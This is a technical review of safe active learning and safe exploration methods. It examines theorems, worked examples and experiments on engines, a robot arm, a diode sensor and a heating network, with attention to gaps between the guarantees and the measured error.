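Zimmer and colleagues divide the accepted risk of a whole run, δ, equally among its N planned measurements, so each is allowed a risk of δ/N. Theorem 1 in their time-series paper justifies this with the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The risk of the whole run is therefore at most N times δ/N, which is δ.

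The union bound does not require the violations to be independent, and it is only slightly loose if they are. With δ = 0.05 and N = 250, each measurement may carry a violation risk of 0.0002. If all 250 had exactly this risk and the violations were independent, the risk of at least one violation would be 4.9 per cent instead of 5.

For single-point measurements, the allowance directly determines the confidence multiplier β. The last column of the table uses the step-length formula for the exponential kernel, starting from a safety value of v = 1 at the last known point.

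| Planned measurements N | Risk allowed for each | Multiplier β | Longest step, in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 2.88 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.0002 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 0.00002 | 4.11 | 0.03 |

With 250 planned measurements, the longest step is about a quarter of what it would be if the user applied the whole 5 per cent to one measurement. Increasing the number from 250 to 2,500 shortens the step much less, because β grows only about as fast as the square root of ln N.

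Near the safety boundary, the algorithm needs more readings to certify an input when β is larger. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, certifying an input where q is 0.05 above the threshold takes about 11 readings with β = 1.64, 16 with β = 2, and about 51 with β = 3.54. The extra readings help establish that the input is safe, but they do little to improve the model's estimate of f elsewhere.

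Zimmer and colleagues recommend the theorem as a rule of thumb for setting the risk per measurement. But in their rail-pressure experiment with 250 ramps, they accepted a risk of at least 0.5 per ramp, a level at which the theorem gives no guarantee.

### How fast the variance falls

The same paper bounds the model's remaining uncertainty about f, starting from how much information each reading contains. Let s be the model's variance for f at an input just before a measurement, and τ² the noise variance. The reading then has variance s + τ². For someone who already knew f, it would have only the noise variance τ². The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information, the amount that the reading reveals about f:

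½ ln(1 + s/τ²)

In the worked example, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of τ² = 0.01, the seed reading gives 2.31 nats of information about the function. After that, a reading at 0.45 would give 1.50 nats, while a second reading at the seed would give only 0.34.

Zimmer and colleagues show that these amounts add up to the total information from the run. This total cannot exceed the maximum information gain γₙ, the most information that n measurements could provide if an experimenter planned them all together and ignored safety. For the squared exponential kernel with d input dimensions, γₙ grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(d+1). It grows much more slowly than n because later measurements increasingly repeat information from earlier ones.

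The next step turns information back into variance. Because the logarithm is concave, every s between 0 and 1 satisfies

s ≤ ln(1 + s/τ²) / ln(1 + 1/τ²)

Adding this up over the run and dividing by n gives

average of s over n measurements ≤ 2γₙ / (n · ln(1 + 1/τ²))

With τ² = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.43γₙ/n, so the average variance at the chosen inputs, computed just before each measurement, falls at least as fast as (ln n)^(d+1)/n, up to a constant factor.

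This rate is useful only in low dimensions. With one input dimension, (ln n)²/n is 0.21 after 100 measurements and 0.05 after 1,000. The rail-pressure model has seven input dimensions because it includes past values of the speed and the actuation. With seven, (ln n)⁸/n is about 2,000 after 100 measurements and 5,200 after 1,000, and it drops below 1 only after about 200 billion. These figures leave out the constant, which would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative in a run of realistic length.

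For ramps, the determinant of the covariance matrix replaces the variance, and a small determinant is weaker evidence of accuracy than a small variance. Two points with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.99 have a determinant of only 0.02, because the two values are nearly equal under the model, but each value is still as uncertain as it was before any data. This problem does not arise with single-point measurements, because the determinant is then the variance.

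### The 2024 correction and changing safe sets

The bound so far covers only the inputs that the algorithm chose to measure. Theorem 2, which Zimmer and colleagues published in 2018 and corrected in 2024, extends it to other inputs. The corrected version pairs each ramp that the algorithm chose with any other ramp from the same starting point. The average determinant of these alternatives falls at the same rate, provided the algorithm ignores safety. This is because the algorithm picks the ramp with the highest determinant at every step, so no alternative from that starting point can have a higher one.

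In the proof, the condition about the starting point apparently replaces the words "an arbitrary scheme". The condition is needed because each ramp begins where the previous one ended, so the algorithm compares its choice only with other ramps that begin at that point.

A comparison with an arbitrary scheme would also fail because a different scheme collects different data and so has different variances. For example, with a squared exponential kernel, a lengthscale of 1 and no noise, three inputs at −1, 0 and 1 all start with a variance of 1, so the entropy rule may measure 0 first. This leaves a variance of 0.63 at the other two, and the average over two measurements is 0.82. Measuring −1 and then 1 instead gives variances of 1 and 0.98, an average of 0.99. Choosing the highest variance at each step therefore does not guarantee the highest average over the run.

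For single-point measurements there is no starting point to share, and the corrected theorem covers every input in the domain.

Theorem 3 extends the result to safe exploration, where the certified set can change at every step, as long as some bounded, convex domain contains everything the algorithm might explore. The reasoning is the same as for Theorem 2. The algorithm measures the most uncertain input in the current certified set, so no other certified input is more uncertain at that step, and the information bound still limits the average uncertainty at the measured inputs.

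(The printed proof also points out that the highest determinant in the certified set is at most the highest in the whole domain. This is true, but it cannot carry the proof, because the highest determinant in the whole domain need not fall if part of the domain is off limits.)

Theorem 3 can therefore hold even when the error on the true safe region is large. In the worked example, the algorithm never certifies the interval from 8 to 10. The average variance in the theorem goes to zero while the variance in that interval stays close to 1.

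The average can also be low when the variance is still high at inputs the algorithm certified late. Suppose a narrow passage opens near the end of a run, and the algorithm takes the last 20 of its 1,000 measurements in a new area where the variance is still 1. These add only 0.02 to the average, even if most of the new area remains unmeasured. This could not happen if the certified set never changed. More data never increase a GP's variance while the kernel stays fixed, so the highest variance at the end would be no greater than the average.

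### Low variance does not guarantee a small error

These theorems concern the model's variance, which equals the expected squared error only if the kernel describes f correctly.

Suppose the true function is sin(2πx) and the algorithm measures it at every multiple of 0.5, where it is zero. Apart from noise, the model's mean is then zero everywhere. With a squared exponential kernel, a lengthscale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation at x = 0.25 is at most 0.085. The true value there is 1, so the error is more than 11 standard deviations. The variance bound holds throughout, but the lengthscale is far too long for this function.

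Fitting the lengthscale during the run would often reveal such a mistake, but the theorems assume a fixed kernel. Zimmer and colleagues refit their kernel during the rail-pressure experiment, so the theorems do not apply to it.

### Uncertainty that no permitted measurement can remove

*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the inputs the algorithm cannot measure and the gap between variance and error. It distinguishes the sampling set S, where the algorithm may measure, from the target set A, where it has to predict well. In safe active learning, S corresponds to the certified safe set, and A should include the whole true safe region.

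They define the irreducible uncertainty η²(x) as the variance of f(x) that would remain for someone who knew f exactly everywhere in S. It is zero inside S and usually positive outside. Their Theorem 3.2 states that after n measurements, every target x satisfies

σₙ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C·γ(n)/√n

Here γ(n) is the most that n measurements in S could reveal about f on A, and C is a constant. For targets inside S, the bound is C′·γ(n)/n with a different constant. The theorem requires the following:

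- The target function follows a GP with a known mean and kernel, and the noise is Gaussian and independent with known variance.
- Both sets are finite and stay the same.
- The maximum information gain grows more slowly than n.
- The information that measurements provide about the targets is submodular, which means that a measurement never becomes more valuable because the algorithm has already taken others.
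- The algorithm chooses each measurement to minimize either the entropy of f on A or the sum of its variances there.

Submodularity can fail even for simple Gaussian quantities. Suppose a target has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two independent inputs. Measuring either input without noise gives 0.34 nats of information about the target, but measuring both gives 1.96 nats. An algorithm that looks only one measurement ahead may therefore underestimate the value of measuring the first input of such a pair.

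Hübotter and colleagues prove that this assumption holds exactly for the entropy version of their rule when f follows a GP and A contains all of S. If the noise is also the same everywhere, the rule reduces to measuring the most uncertain input in S. The standard safe active learning loop therefore already follows the rule that the theorem requires, although its certified set does not stay fixed.

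#### A bound on the actual error

Theorem 3.3 replaces the random function with a fixed one that has a finite RKHS norm ‖f‖, the measure of size and irregularity that the SafeOpt theorem also uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all n and all targets:

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙ · (η(x) + ν(n))

βₙ = ‖f‖ + ρ√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The term ν(n) is the square root of the vanishing part of Theorem 3.2, and ρ describes the size of the noise. Submodularity and a slowly growing γₙ are still necessary.

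This bounds the actual error, but the user has to know the right kernel and an upper bound on ‖f‖. In the sine example, the function has a large norm under the chosen kernel, so a correct βₙ would be large. A user who assumed ‖f‖ ≤ 1 would get an error bound smaller than the true error.

Outside the sampling set, the bound does not shrink to zero. Its irreducible part, βₙη(x), even increases slowly as data accumulate, because βₙ grows with n. βₙ grows because the proof has to hold for the noise in all measurements at once, so the increase does not mean that the predictions get worse.

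#### The irreducible part for the exponential kernel

For the exponential kernel in one dimension, the step-length calculation already contains the irreducible variance. At a distance of d lengthscales beyond the sampling set, with a prior variance of 1, it is

η² = 1 − e⁻²ᵈ

| Distance d, in lengthscales | Irreducible variance | Irreducible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
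| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only a tenth of a lengthscale beyond the sampling set, the best possible prediction has a typical error of 43 per cent of the prior standard deviation. Beyond two lengthscales, knowing the function perfectly on the sampling set barely reduces the error.

The irreducible variance is lower in a gap with measurable inputs on both sides than in one with measurable inputs on only one side. At the middle of a two-sided gap, d lengthscales from either edge, it is tanh(d). For d = 0.1 this is 0.10, compared with 0.18 at the same distance from the edge of a one-sided gap. For d = 1 it is 0.76, compared with 0.86.

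The formula also gives the remaining error in the worked example. Suppose f has an exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 1, and the algorithm learns f perfectly from −2 to 3. The interval from 8 to 10 is at least five lengthscales away, so the expected squared error there is practically 1. This interval makes up two of the seven units of the true safe region, so the root of the expected mean square error over the whole region is √(2/7), or about 0.53. More measurements from −2 to 3 cannot lower this value, because the error there is already zero.

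#### Why smooth kernels do not solve the problem

For the squared exponential kernel, which Hübotter and colleagues call the Gaussian kernel, the irreducible uncertainty is in principle zero if S contains an interval. The exact values on that interval determine all the derivatives there, and these determine the whole function.

In practice, noise makes the higher derivatives impossible to estimate. Suppose the known interval is one lengthscale long and the goal is to predict f two lengthscales beyond its end. In the Taylor series, the sixth derivative typically contributes about 9 prior standard deviations to the prediction, and contributions become small only around the twentieth derivative. These large terms nearly cancel, so each derivative must be accurate.

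A simple way to estimate the sixth derivative is to take readings at seven evenly spaced inputs, combine them with alternating signs and divide by the sixth power of the spacing. With a spacing of one sixth, this division multiplies the result, including its noise, by 46,656. If each reading has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate has a noise standard deviation of about 140,000, while the derivative is typically about 100. Averaging the noise down to the size of the derivative would take almost two million readings at each of the seven inputs.

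The same difficulty appears in the constant C in Theorem 3.2. The proof uses a constant that includes the number of inputs in S divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when neighbouring inputs have nearly identical values.

With 101 candidates spaced 0.05 apart from −2 to 3 and a lengthscale of 1, the constant is about 8,000 for the exponential kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, the smallest eigenvalue is below 10⁻²² and the constant exceeds 10²⁴. The theorem correctly describes the limit for unlimited data, but for this kernel it gives no useful bound on the error outside the sampling set at any realistic n. The bound for inputs inside S does not contain the smallest eigenvalue.

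### What carries over when the safe set grows

Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 assume a fixed sampling set, but the certified set in safe active learning is meant to grow. In an appendix, Hübotter and colleagues show that learning about older inputs continues after new ones are added. If the certified set never shrinks, the prior variance is 1, and there is little noise, the variance at an input is at most about 2γ_T/T when T measurements have been made since it was certified.

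For each input, T therefore counts the measurements made since that input entered the safe set. After 1,000 measurements, T is 1,000 for an input in the initial safe set and 100 for one that the algorithm certified at measurement 900. An input that has just entered the set has no useful bound yet. The argument fails if a refit shrinks the certified set, which the paper prevents by never allowing a confidence interval to widen.

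Theorem C.34 in the same appendix accounts for both the growth of the safe set and learning. It divides the run into blocks of n′ measurements, each long enough to bring the vanishing part of the uncertainty below a chosen tolerance if the safe set does not change. In each block, either the set gains at least one input or the algorithm has finished. With |S*| truly safe inputs, the algorithm must therefore finish within (|S*| + 1)·n′ measurements. For the 142 safe candidates in the worked example and a block length of 100, the limit is 14,300 measurements.

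By then, with high probability, three things hold:

- The algorithm has measured only safe inputs.
- The certified set includes every target in the reachable safe region.
- At each of those targets, the confidence interval for every modelled function, including f, is narrower than the tolerance.

Under this theorem, the target set may shrink but not grow. To cover the whole reachable region, it must include every input that might be safe but is not yet certified. For safe active learning, a suitable target set is every input that the model has not yet ruled out as unsafe.

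Safe active learning needs a bound on the error throughout the reachable safe region, and this result comes closest to providing one. It covers the final certified set as well as inputs certified along the way, but it holds only for a finite number of safe inputs. For continuous domains, the guarantee from Hübotter and colleagues covers only the region the algorithm can reach in a fixed number of expansions.

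The definition of reachability also includes irreducible uncertainty about the safety function q. An input can join the set only if q exceeds the threshold there by at least β times the sum of the irreducible standard deviation and a tolerance. For the exponential kernel, with a threshold of 0, β = 2 and no tolerance, an input where q = 1 can join only if it is within 0.14 lengthscales of the set. Irreducible uncertainty about q therefore limits where the algorithm can measure f.

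### An equilibrium between the model and the safe zone

In reinforcement learning, the link is even closer, because the function being learned often determines which actions are safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a system in which each state and action lead to exactly one next state. The algorithm does not know that next state, but starts with a list of candidates for each state–action pair. It may try a pair only if every candidate is safe and offers a further permitted action. Yang, Zheng and Li call the set of permitted pairs the feasible zone.

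Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current lists.
2. Try every pair in that zone, which reduces its list to the true next state. Then use a known Lipschitz constant L to remove impossible next states from the lists of pairs outside the zone.

Shorter lists can make more pairs permissible, which yields more data. Yang and colleagues prove that the lists never get longer and the zone never shrinks. When neither changes in an iteration, the method has reached an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest possible under the current model and the model is as precise as data from that zone can make it. With a finite number of states and actions, the method reaches this equilibrium after finitely many iterations.

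At the equilibrium, the model is exact inside the explored zone because there is no noise, but it can remain uncertain outside that zone. The result proves that exploration stops at a consistent point, but the explored zone can still be smaller than the largest safe zone possible under the true system.

Finding the shortest lists exactly is computationally hard, so the practical version uses a simpler test that may leave some impossible next states on the lists. Exploration remains safe but can reach fewer states.

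Yang and colleagues measured reach and uncertainty on a double integrator, a simple system in which the action changes the speed and the speed changes the position. They counted the superfluous next states for each state–action pair, with separate counts inside and outside the largest zone feasible under the true system.

| Assumed L | Share of the largest zone explored | Superfluous next states inside it | Superfluous next states outside it |
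|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 100% | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 1.90 | 100% | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 1.08% | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| 2.50 | 0.84% | 11.8 | 12.0 |

When L is raised from 1.90 to 2.00, exploration stops almost immediately, and the model's uncertainty remains about as high inside the true zone as outside it. Exploration also depends on the amount of prior knowledge. When Yang and colleagues gave the method the exact model within one unit of the centre, it explored 0.44 per cent of the largest zone, but when they extended the radius to two units, it explored the whole zone.

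On a pendulum, the method stopped after 14 iterations, having covered 52 per cent of the largest zone. An average of 6.4 superfluous next states per pair remained inside that zone and 24.9 outside it. Yang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the missing 48 per cent no version of their method could reach and how much they lost by using the simplified test. In both tasks, however, low coverage and high uncertainty in the true zone occurred together, as the theory predicts.

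### Guarantees for systems with random disturbances

The equilibrium result assumes that each action has a certain outcome. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, allow continuous random disturbances, such as wind acting on a drone. For each control plan and time, their method learns the probability distribution of the system's state. It also estimates the probability that the state is safe and the probability that the system can return to its starting conditions for another trial. The algorithm measures the plan and time with the highest uncertainty among those that pass both tests, and stops when the highest uncertainty falls below a level η. (This η is a chosen threshold, not the irreducible uncertainty above.)

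Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees, with high probability, that every plan the algorithm tries meets the required safety probability, and that on the final certified set the errors in the state distribution and in the two probabilities are at most constants times η. This bounds the actual error for an unknown system and requires no prior model of its dynamics. However, the dynamics have to be smooth, and the user has to know at least one safe plan and limits on the RKHS norms of the safety and return functions.

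The guarantee requires many trial runs. For sufficiently smooth systems, the algorithm stops after N iterations, where N grows at most like 1/η³, and each plan needs on the order of N³ trial runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 iterations would take a million trial runs each, or 100 million in total.

The theorem also sets no minimum size for the final certified set. The algorithm can satisfy the theorem by certifying only a few plans and learning them well, even if many other safe plans exist.

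Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a point moving in a square 20 units wide, with disturbances strongest around one location. They ran 1,000 iterations with different limits on the probability of being unsafe, and applied the same limit to the probability of failing to return. They then compared the predicted safety probabilities with simulated ones for 1,000 randomly selected plans.

| Permitted probability of being unsafe | Mean squared error of the predicted safety probability |
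|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

The error is about 300 times higher with the strictest limit than with none. All three restricted runs did worse than a model that always predicts a safety probability of 0.5, which would have a mean squared error of at most 0.25. This is probably because this kind of regression predicts values near zero far from its data. If so, many of the badly predicted plans are safe, but the model predicts that they are almost certainly unsafe.

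These results do not contradict the theorem, because many of the random test plans lie outside the certified set. They show that a guarantee on that set implies little about plans outside it. The test plans also include some that are truly unsafe, so the table does not give the error on the true safe region either.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a different pair of guarantees, one about safety and one about learning. To explore, its algorithm considers only policies it judges safe and chooses the one whose path passes through states where the model of the system is most uncertain. With high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the algorithm also finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in a reachable set.

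The required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, which contributes a factor of 10¹² for episodes of 100 steps. The theorem gives no bound on the model's error, even within the reachable set.

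## Trials on robots, engines and sensors

On a physical system, nobody knows the true safe region. An experimenter can count the measurements that broke the limit, so the violation rate is as easy to obtain as in a simulation. Safe coverage and the false-safe rate are harder to obtain, because both depend on whether settings the algorithm never tried are safe, and someone would have to try them to find out. Test data can come only from settings that someone was willing to run, so the measured RMSE leaves out safe settings that everyone avoided.

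The consequences of a violation can range from scratches and unwanted shutdowns to a crashed drone or a destroyed engine, and Zimmer and colleagues recommend choosing the permitted risk accordingly. Their trial on the fuel system of a real car never exceeded the 18 MPa limit. They measured the error on three recordings from the car, one made with the safe active learning algorithm, one with ramps and one with chirps, which are oscillations of changing frequency. A model trained on the algorithm's data predicted the ramp recording at least as well as one trained on chirp data, and the chirp recording at least as well as one trained on ramp data. These recordings don't measure the error at safe settings that none of the three signals reached. Zimmer and colleagues used a simulator to measure coverage of the safe region.

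### Backup policies on a robot arm

GoSafe can cross an unsafe gap because it tries uncertified inputs with a backup ready to stop the trial. However, it has to explore the system's possible states on a coarse grid, which is difficult with more than three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes the grid and applies the idea to a robot arm whose six state variables are the position and velocity of its hand in three dimensions.

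In this work, an input is a setting of the arm's controller, such as how stiffly it corrects deviations from a path. The safety function is the smallest safety margin during the movement, for example the shortest distance to a wall. GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, it explores the certified settings as SafeOpt does. It also stores every state the arm passes through, together with the setting in use. Each stored pair is a backup, because a setting that once carried the arm safely onwards from a state will do so again, however the arm got there.

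In the second stage, GoSafeOpt runs the most uncertain setting outside the certified set and monitors the arm's state. The trial may continue as long as at least one backup satisfies

l ≥ L·(d + D)

Here l is the lower bound on the safety value of the backup's setting, and d is the distance between the arm's current state and the stored one. L limits how fast the safety value can change with the state, and D is the farthest the state can move before the next check. With l = 0.5, L = 2 and D = 0.05, a backup passes if the arm is at most 0.20 from its stored state. If no backup passes, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest margin. Because the previous check succeeded, the arm is at most 0.25 from a stored state, which is just close enough for that backup to be safe.

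If the trial ends without a switch, the setting joins the certified set and the first stage resumes from there. In safe active learning, such a setting could serve as seed data in a separate safe region. After a switch, the algorithm puts the setting aside and reconsiders it after finding more backups. The setting may well be safe, since a switch only means that no backup was close enough.

The safety guarantee needs much the same assumptions as SafeOpt's about the seed data, the functions and the noise, and three more:

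- The current state and the controller setting determine everything that happens next.
- The algorithm measures the state at regular intervals, and the user knows D.
- Safety depends on the worst moment of a trial. A limit on accumulated cost does not qualify, because the trial could use up most of the allowance before the switch.

If a system can go from safe to damaged between two readings, D is large, so hardly any backup passes the test and the algorithm rarely gets beyond the certified set.

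#### The claim about the global optimum

Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt gets within ε of the global safe optimum after finitely many trials, but only if the optimum is "discoverable", meaning that at some point in the run it lies in the reachable set of the settings certified so far. If the optimum is in a separate region, a trial must therefore first land in that region and finish without a switch. This condition qualifies their description of GoSafeOpt as provably able to find the best safe setting anywhere, including in separate regions.

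Sukhija and colleagues show that the search will reach the optimum if some setting from which the optimum is reachable takes the arm only through states that have a suitable backup. The search cannot enter a safe region if every setting in it takes the arm through states far from those visited in earlier safe trials. They argue that this is rarely a problem, because near-optimal settings tend to visit states similar to those visited by other safe settings. That is plausible when the task is to follow a given path, since all good controllers stay close to it. But safe active learning also needs accurate predictions for controllers that follow the path badly without hitting the wall, and these are more likely to visit unfamiliar states.

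The experiments also used a simplified test for switching to a backup, which compares the current state with only some of the stored ones. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no optimality guarantee. In a one-dimensional example with two safe regions, they varied the lengths of the local and global stages. With one local trial followed by up to ten global ones, the algorithm got stuck at a poor setting within the 20 trials of each run because it had too few backups to explore further.

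#### Results in simulation and on the arm

The clearest evidence for crossing a gap between safe regions comes from a simulated task with two controller parameters. Sukhija and colleagues ran a grid search on this task, which they could not have done on the real arm, and found a separate safe region. SafeOpt never reached that region in 20 runs of 200 trials each. GoSafeOpt reached it and found a setting whose value was within 0.007 of the best on the grid.

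On average, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's trials in this task were safe, or about four failures in 4,000 trials. All the failures occurred in the first stage, with settings that the algorithm had certified, and none in the trials that relied on a backup. The confidence multiplier β was 4, so a correct safety model would have averaged at most 0.13 failures in 4,000 trials. In a second simulated task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no failures. An optimizer that merely discourages unsafe trials found similarly good controllers, but had more than 15 unsafe trials on average.

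The hardware trial used a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, which had to follow a path close to a wall. The algorithm tuned three stiffness factors between 0 and 1.2, where 1 is the manufacturer's setting, and started each at 0.6. Three runs of 50 trials each produced no failures. If the risk of failure had been the same in all 150 trials and independent between them, this result would rule out a failure rate above 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

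GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger parameter spaces, but Sukhija and colleagues could not prove that the real robot arm has separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt may instead have explored a single region faster than SafeOpt would have. It recommended 1.2, the highest value allowed, in two of the three directions, so better settings may lie outside the permitted range.

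Sukhija and colleagues measured success by the quality of the best controller, averaged over the three runs. They did not test how well the model predicted the performance of other settings, so the trial gives no estimate of the model's error on the safe region. It also cannot show how many safe settings the algorithm left untried, including those it set aside after switching to a backup.

### Faster safety calculations for engine measurements

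Certifying that a whole ramp of engine settings is safe takes far more computation than certifying a single point, and expensive equipment and staff may have to wait for the result. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method. The experiments are simulations of the fuel-injection system, with a known ground truth, although the abstract refers to a real-world engine example.

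The usual method draws many random versions of the safety function from the GP along the ramp and counts how many fall below the threshold. If the permitted risk is 0.001, a borderline ramp produces only about one failure in 1,000 draws, too few for a reliable estimate. Reducing the sampling error to a tenth of the permitted risk takes about 100,000 draws.

Tebbe and colleagues estimate a median instead. With the threshold at 0, they calculate how far each draw falls below the GP's mean at every point of the ramp, and divide this shortfall by the mean. A value of 1 then means that the draw has reached the threshold. Let m be the median, over all draws, of the largest value along the ramp, and let s be the largest standard deviation of the scaled shortfall at any point. The Borell–TIS inequality, a theorem about the maxima of Gaussian processes, gives

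P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m)/s)

With m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, for example, the risk is at most 0.0002. Estimating a median takes far fewer draws than estimating the probability of a rare event, because half of all draws fall on each side of the median.

The new methods also adapt the number of draws, starting with 100 and doubling until the evidence is clear enough to accept or reject the ramp. The preferred version accepts a ramp if either the median bound or the direct count shows that it is safe, but rejects a ramp using only the direct count, because the bound can overstate the risk.

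All methods had the same computing time. With a permitted risk of 0.001 per ramp, the averages over ten runs were:

| Method | Iterations | RMSE | Share of domain classified correctly | Unsafe training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws | 12.5 | 11.72 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Adaptive number of draws | 94.9 | 11.54 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Median bound | 131.1 | 11.07 | 61% | 7.8 |
| Combination | 134.3 | 10.92 | 62% | 10.8 |

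The combined method completed almost eleven times as many iterations as the fixed method, but its RMSE was only 7 per cent lower. On a simpler test function with two inputs, six times as many iterations halved the error. The engine model has seven inputs, so each new ramp covers a much smaller part of the domain.

Some of the speed advantage comes from the choice of baseline. The fixed method used about 3.3 million draws for each safety calculation on the engine, whatever the permitted risk. At a permitted risk of 0.1, that many draws reduces the sampling error to 0.2 per cent of the limit, but 10,000 draws would have reduced it to 3 per cent. The time budget covers only computation. On a real engine, each ramp also takes time to run, so faster computation would increase the number of measurements by less.

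The larger problem is the number of unsafe training points. At a risk of 0.001 per ramp, a run of about 134 ramps should average at most 0.13 unsafe ramps, but the combined method collected 10.8 unsafe points. Several points could belong to the same ramp, but even one unsafe ramp per run would be far more than expected. The fixed method collected a similar number of unsafe points per iteration, so the faster calculation is probably not the cause. More likely, the GP was too confident about the safety function, and calculating the risk under the GP more accurately cannot correct that.

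Tebbe and colleagues had access to the ground truth, but neither of their accuracy measures isolates the safe region. They report one RMSE against the ground truth, without separate values for safe and unsafe inputs. Their classification score covers the whole domain and uses the model's best guess without a safety margin, so a model can improve its score by recognizing unsafe inputs without certifying any more of the safe region.

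### A diode sensor that wears out

*Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* reports a campaign on real hardware, a gallium-oxide diode that senses hydrogen and temperature. The researchers wanted to learn how the diode degrades at temperatures from 350 to 550 °C and hydrogen concentrations from 0 to 800 parts per million (ppm). They used the rectification ratio, which is the forward current divided by the current that leaks backwards at the same voltage, as both the target and the safety function. A lasting drop in this ratio is a sign of damage.

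The diode ages during the campaign, so the true safe region shrinks. Measurement times are also unpredictable, because the platform waits for the temperature, gas flow and current to settle. The algorithm therefore treats time as a third input and checks each condition over a range of possible completion times, using a β of 3.5. Its "safe fraction" setting of 0.95, which is unrelated to safe coverage, requires the cautious estimate to meet the threshold for at least 95 per cent of those times.

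The algorithm also has a trust region, which limits how far a new condition can be from one already measured as safe. The limits were 25 °C and 100 ppm for the first five iterations after the seed data, and 50 °C and 200 ppm after that. This offers some protection when the GP is overconfident, for example because its lengthscale is too long. But it also prevents the algorithm from crossing an unsafe band of temperatures more than 50 °C wide, even if the GP predicts with high confidence that the other side is safe.

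#### A safe phase and a destructive phase

Phase 1 consisted of 100 iterations with a fixed threshold, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 150 in another. The acquisition rule favoured conditions with high uncertainty, conditions far from earlier measurements and conditions not revisited for some time. Only one measurement fell below the threshold. The researchers attribute it to a measurement fault, because three of its four voltage sweeps gave unusually low ratios while the measurements just before and after it were reliable.

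In phase 2, which ran for another 100 iterations, the researchers let the algorithm push the diode into riskier conditions by lowering the threshold towards 1, the value for a diode that no longer rectifies. The remaining distance halved every 2.8 iterations. After fewer than 50 iterations, the threshold was practically 1, and the algorithm then measured wherever its uncertainty was highest, with no safety limit. Of the 100 measurements in this phase, 24 fell below the phase 1 threshold, and 9 of these were also below the relaxed threshold then in force.

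If a device is cheap enough to sacrifice, a second phase like this lets the experimenter measure conditions the algorithm avoided in the first. For the diode, however, it cannot show how much of the safe region phase 1 missed, because a low reading late in the campaign may be due to wear, and the same condition may have been safe when the diode was new.

#### How the researchers checked the learned surface

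Before running the algorithm on hardware, the researchers tested it on a formula for the rectification ratio, so they knew the true surface. The ratio starts at 100 under mild conditions and falls towards 1 as temperature, hydrogen concentration and time increase. With this test's threshold of 10, about 16 per cent of the domain is safe at the start and about 0.3 per cent is safe after 100 iterations of about five minutes each.

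The learned surface closely matched the true one where the algorithm had taken many measurements. Where data were sparse, some predictions were still accurate, but others had larger errors. The researchers compare individual conditions and map the error but do not give an average error for the safe region.

They also report that the errors became uniformly small late in the run. By then the algorithm was measuring without a safety limit, so this result does not show how accurate a model restricted to safe measurements would be. The true surface had also become almost flat. After 200 iterations its highest value was only about 2.5, so a model that predicted a ratio of 1 everywhere would have been wrong by at most about 1.5.

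For the real device, the researchers checked a different model. They removed the unsafe and faulty measurements and used data from about the first 133 hours to predict the diode's current over 1,000 hours. They compared the predictions with recordings from a second diode, taken from another batch and kept at 400 °C under four hydrogen concentrations. The model reproduced the rapid initial change and the later levelling off. Its largest errors were at 200 ppm, where it underestimated the current late in the test.

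These recordings were not an independent test set, because the researchers had also used them to choose the form of the model. The comparison also covers only the current at a single temperature, not the rectification ratio over the whole range. It therefore cannot show errors at other temperatures, or whether the model used to certify conditions during the campaign was accurate in parts of the safe region with few measurements.

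### Predictive control of a heating network

In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) limit learning to what a controller needs. Their method uses model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead with a model of the system. They simulate one day in a district heating network, which carries hot water from a central station to buildings.

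At each decision point, the algorithm calculates the cost of a cautious plan, which must be safe under all plausible models, and of an optimistic plan, which only has to work under one favourable model. If the costs differ by more than a set amount, the algorithm looks for informative measurements within the cautious limits. Otherwise it stops exploring and only tries to reduce the cost. In the simulation, exploration ended at about 4 a.m., and the temperatures and power stayed within their limits all day.

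| Controller | Cost for the day |
|---|---|
| Constant supply temperature | €7,458.89 |
| Learning controller | €7,207.62 |
| Controller with the exact model | €7,199.90 |

The learning controller cost only 0.1 per cent more than the one with the exact model, but its model could still be poor in some safe conditions, because a low cost requires accurate predictions only for the operating conditions that matter to the plan. Boca de Giuli and colleagues plot the error in the model's parameters, which declines over the day without reaching zero, but they give no figure for it and no prediction error over the safe region.

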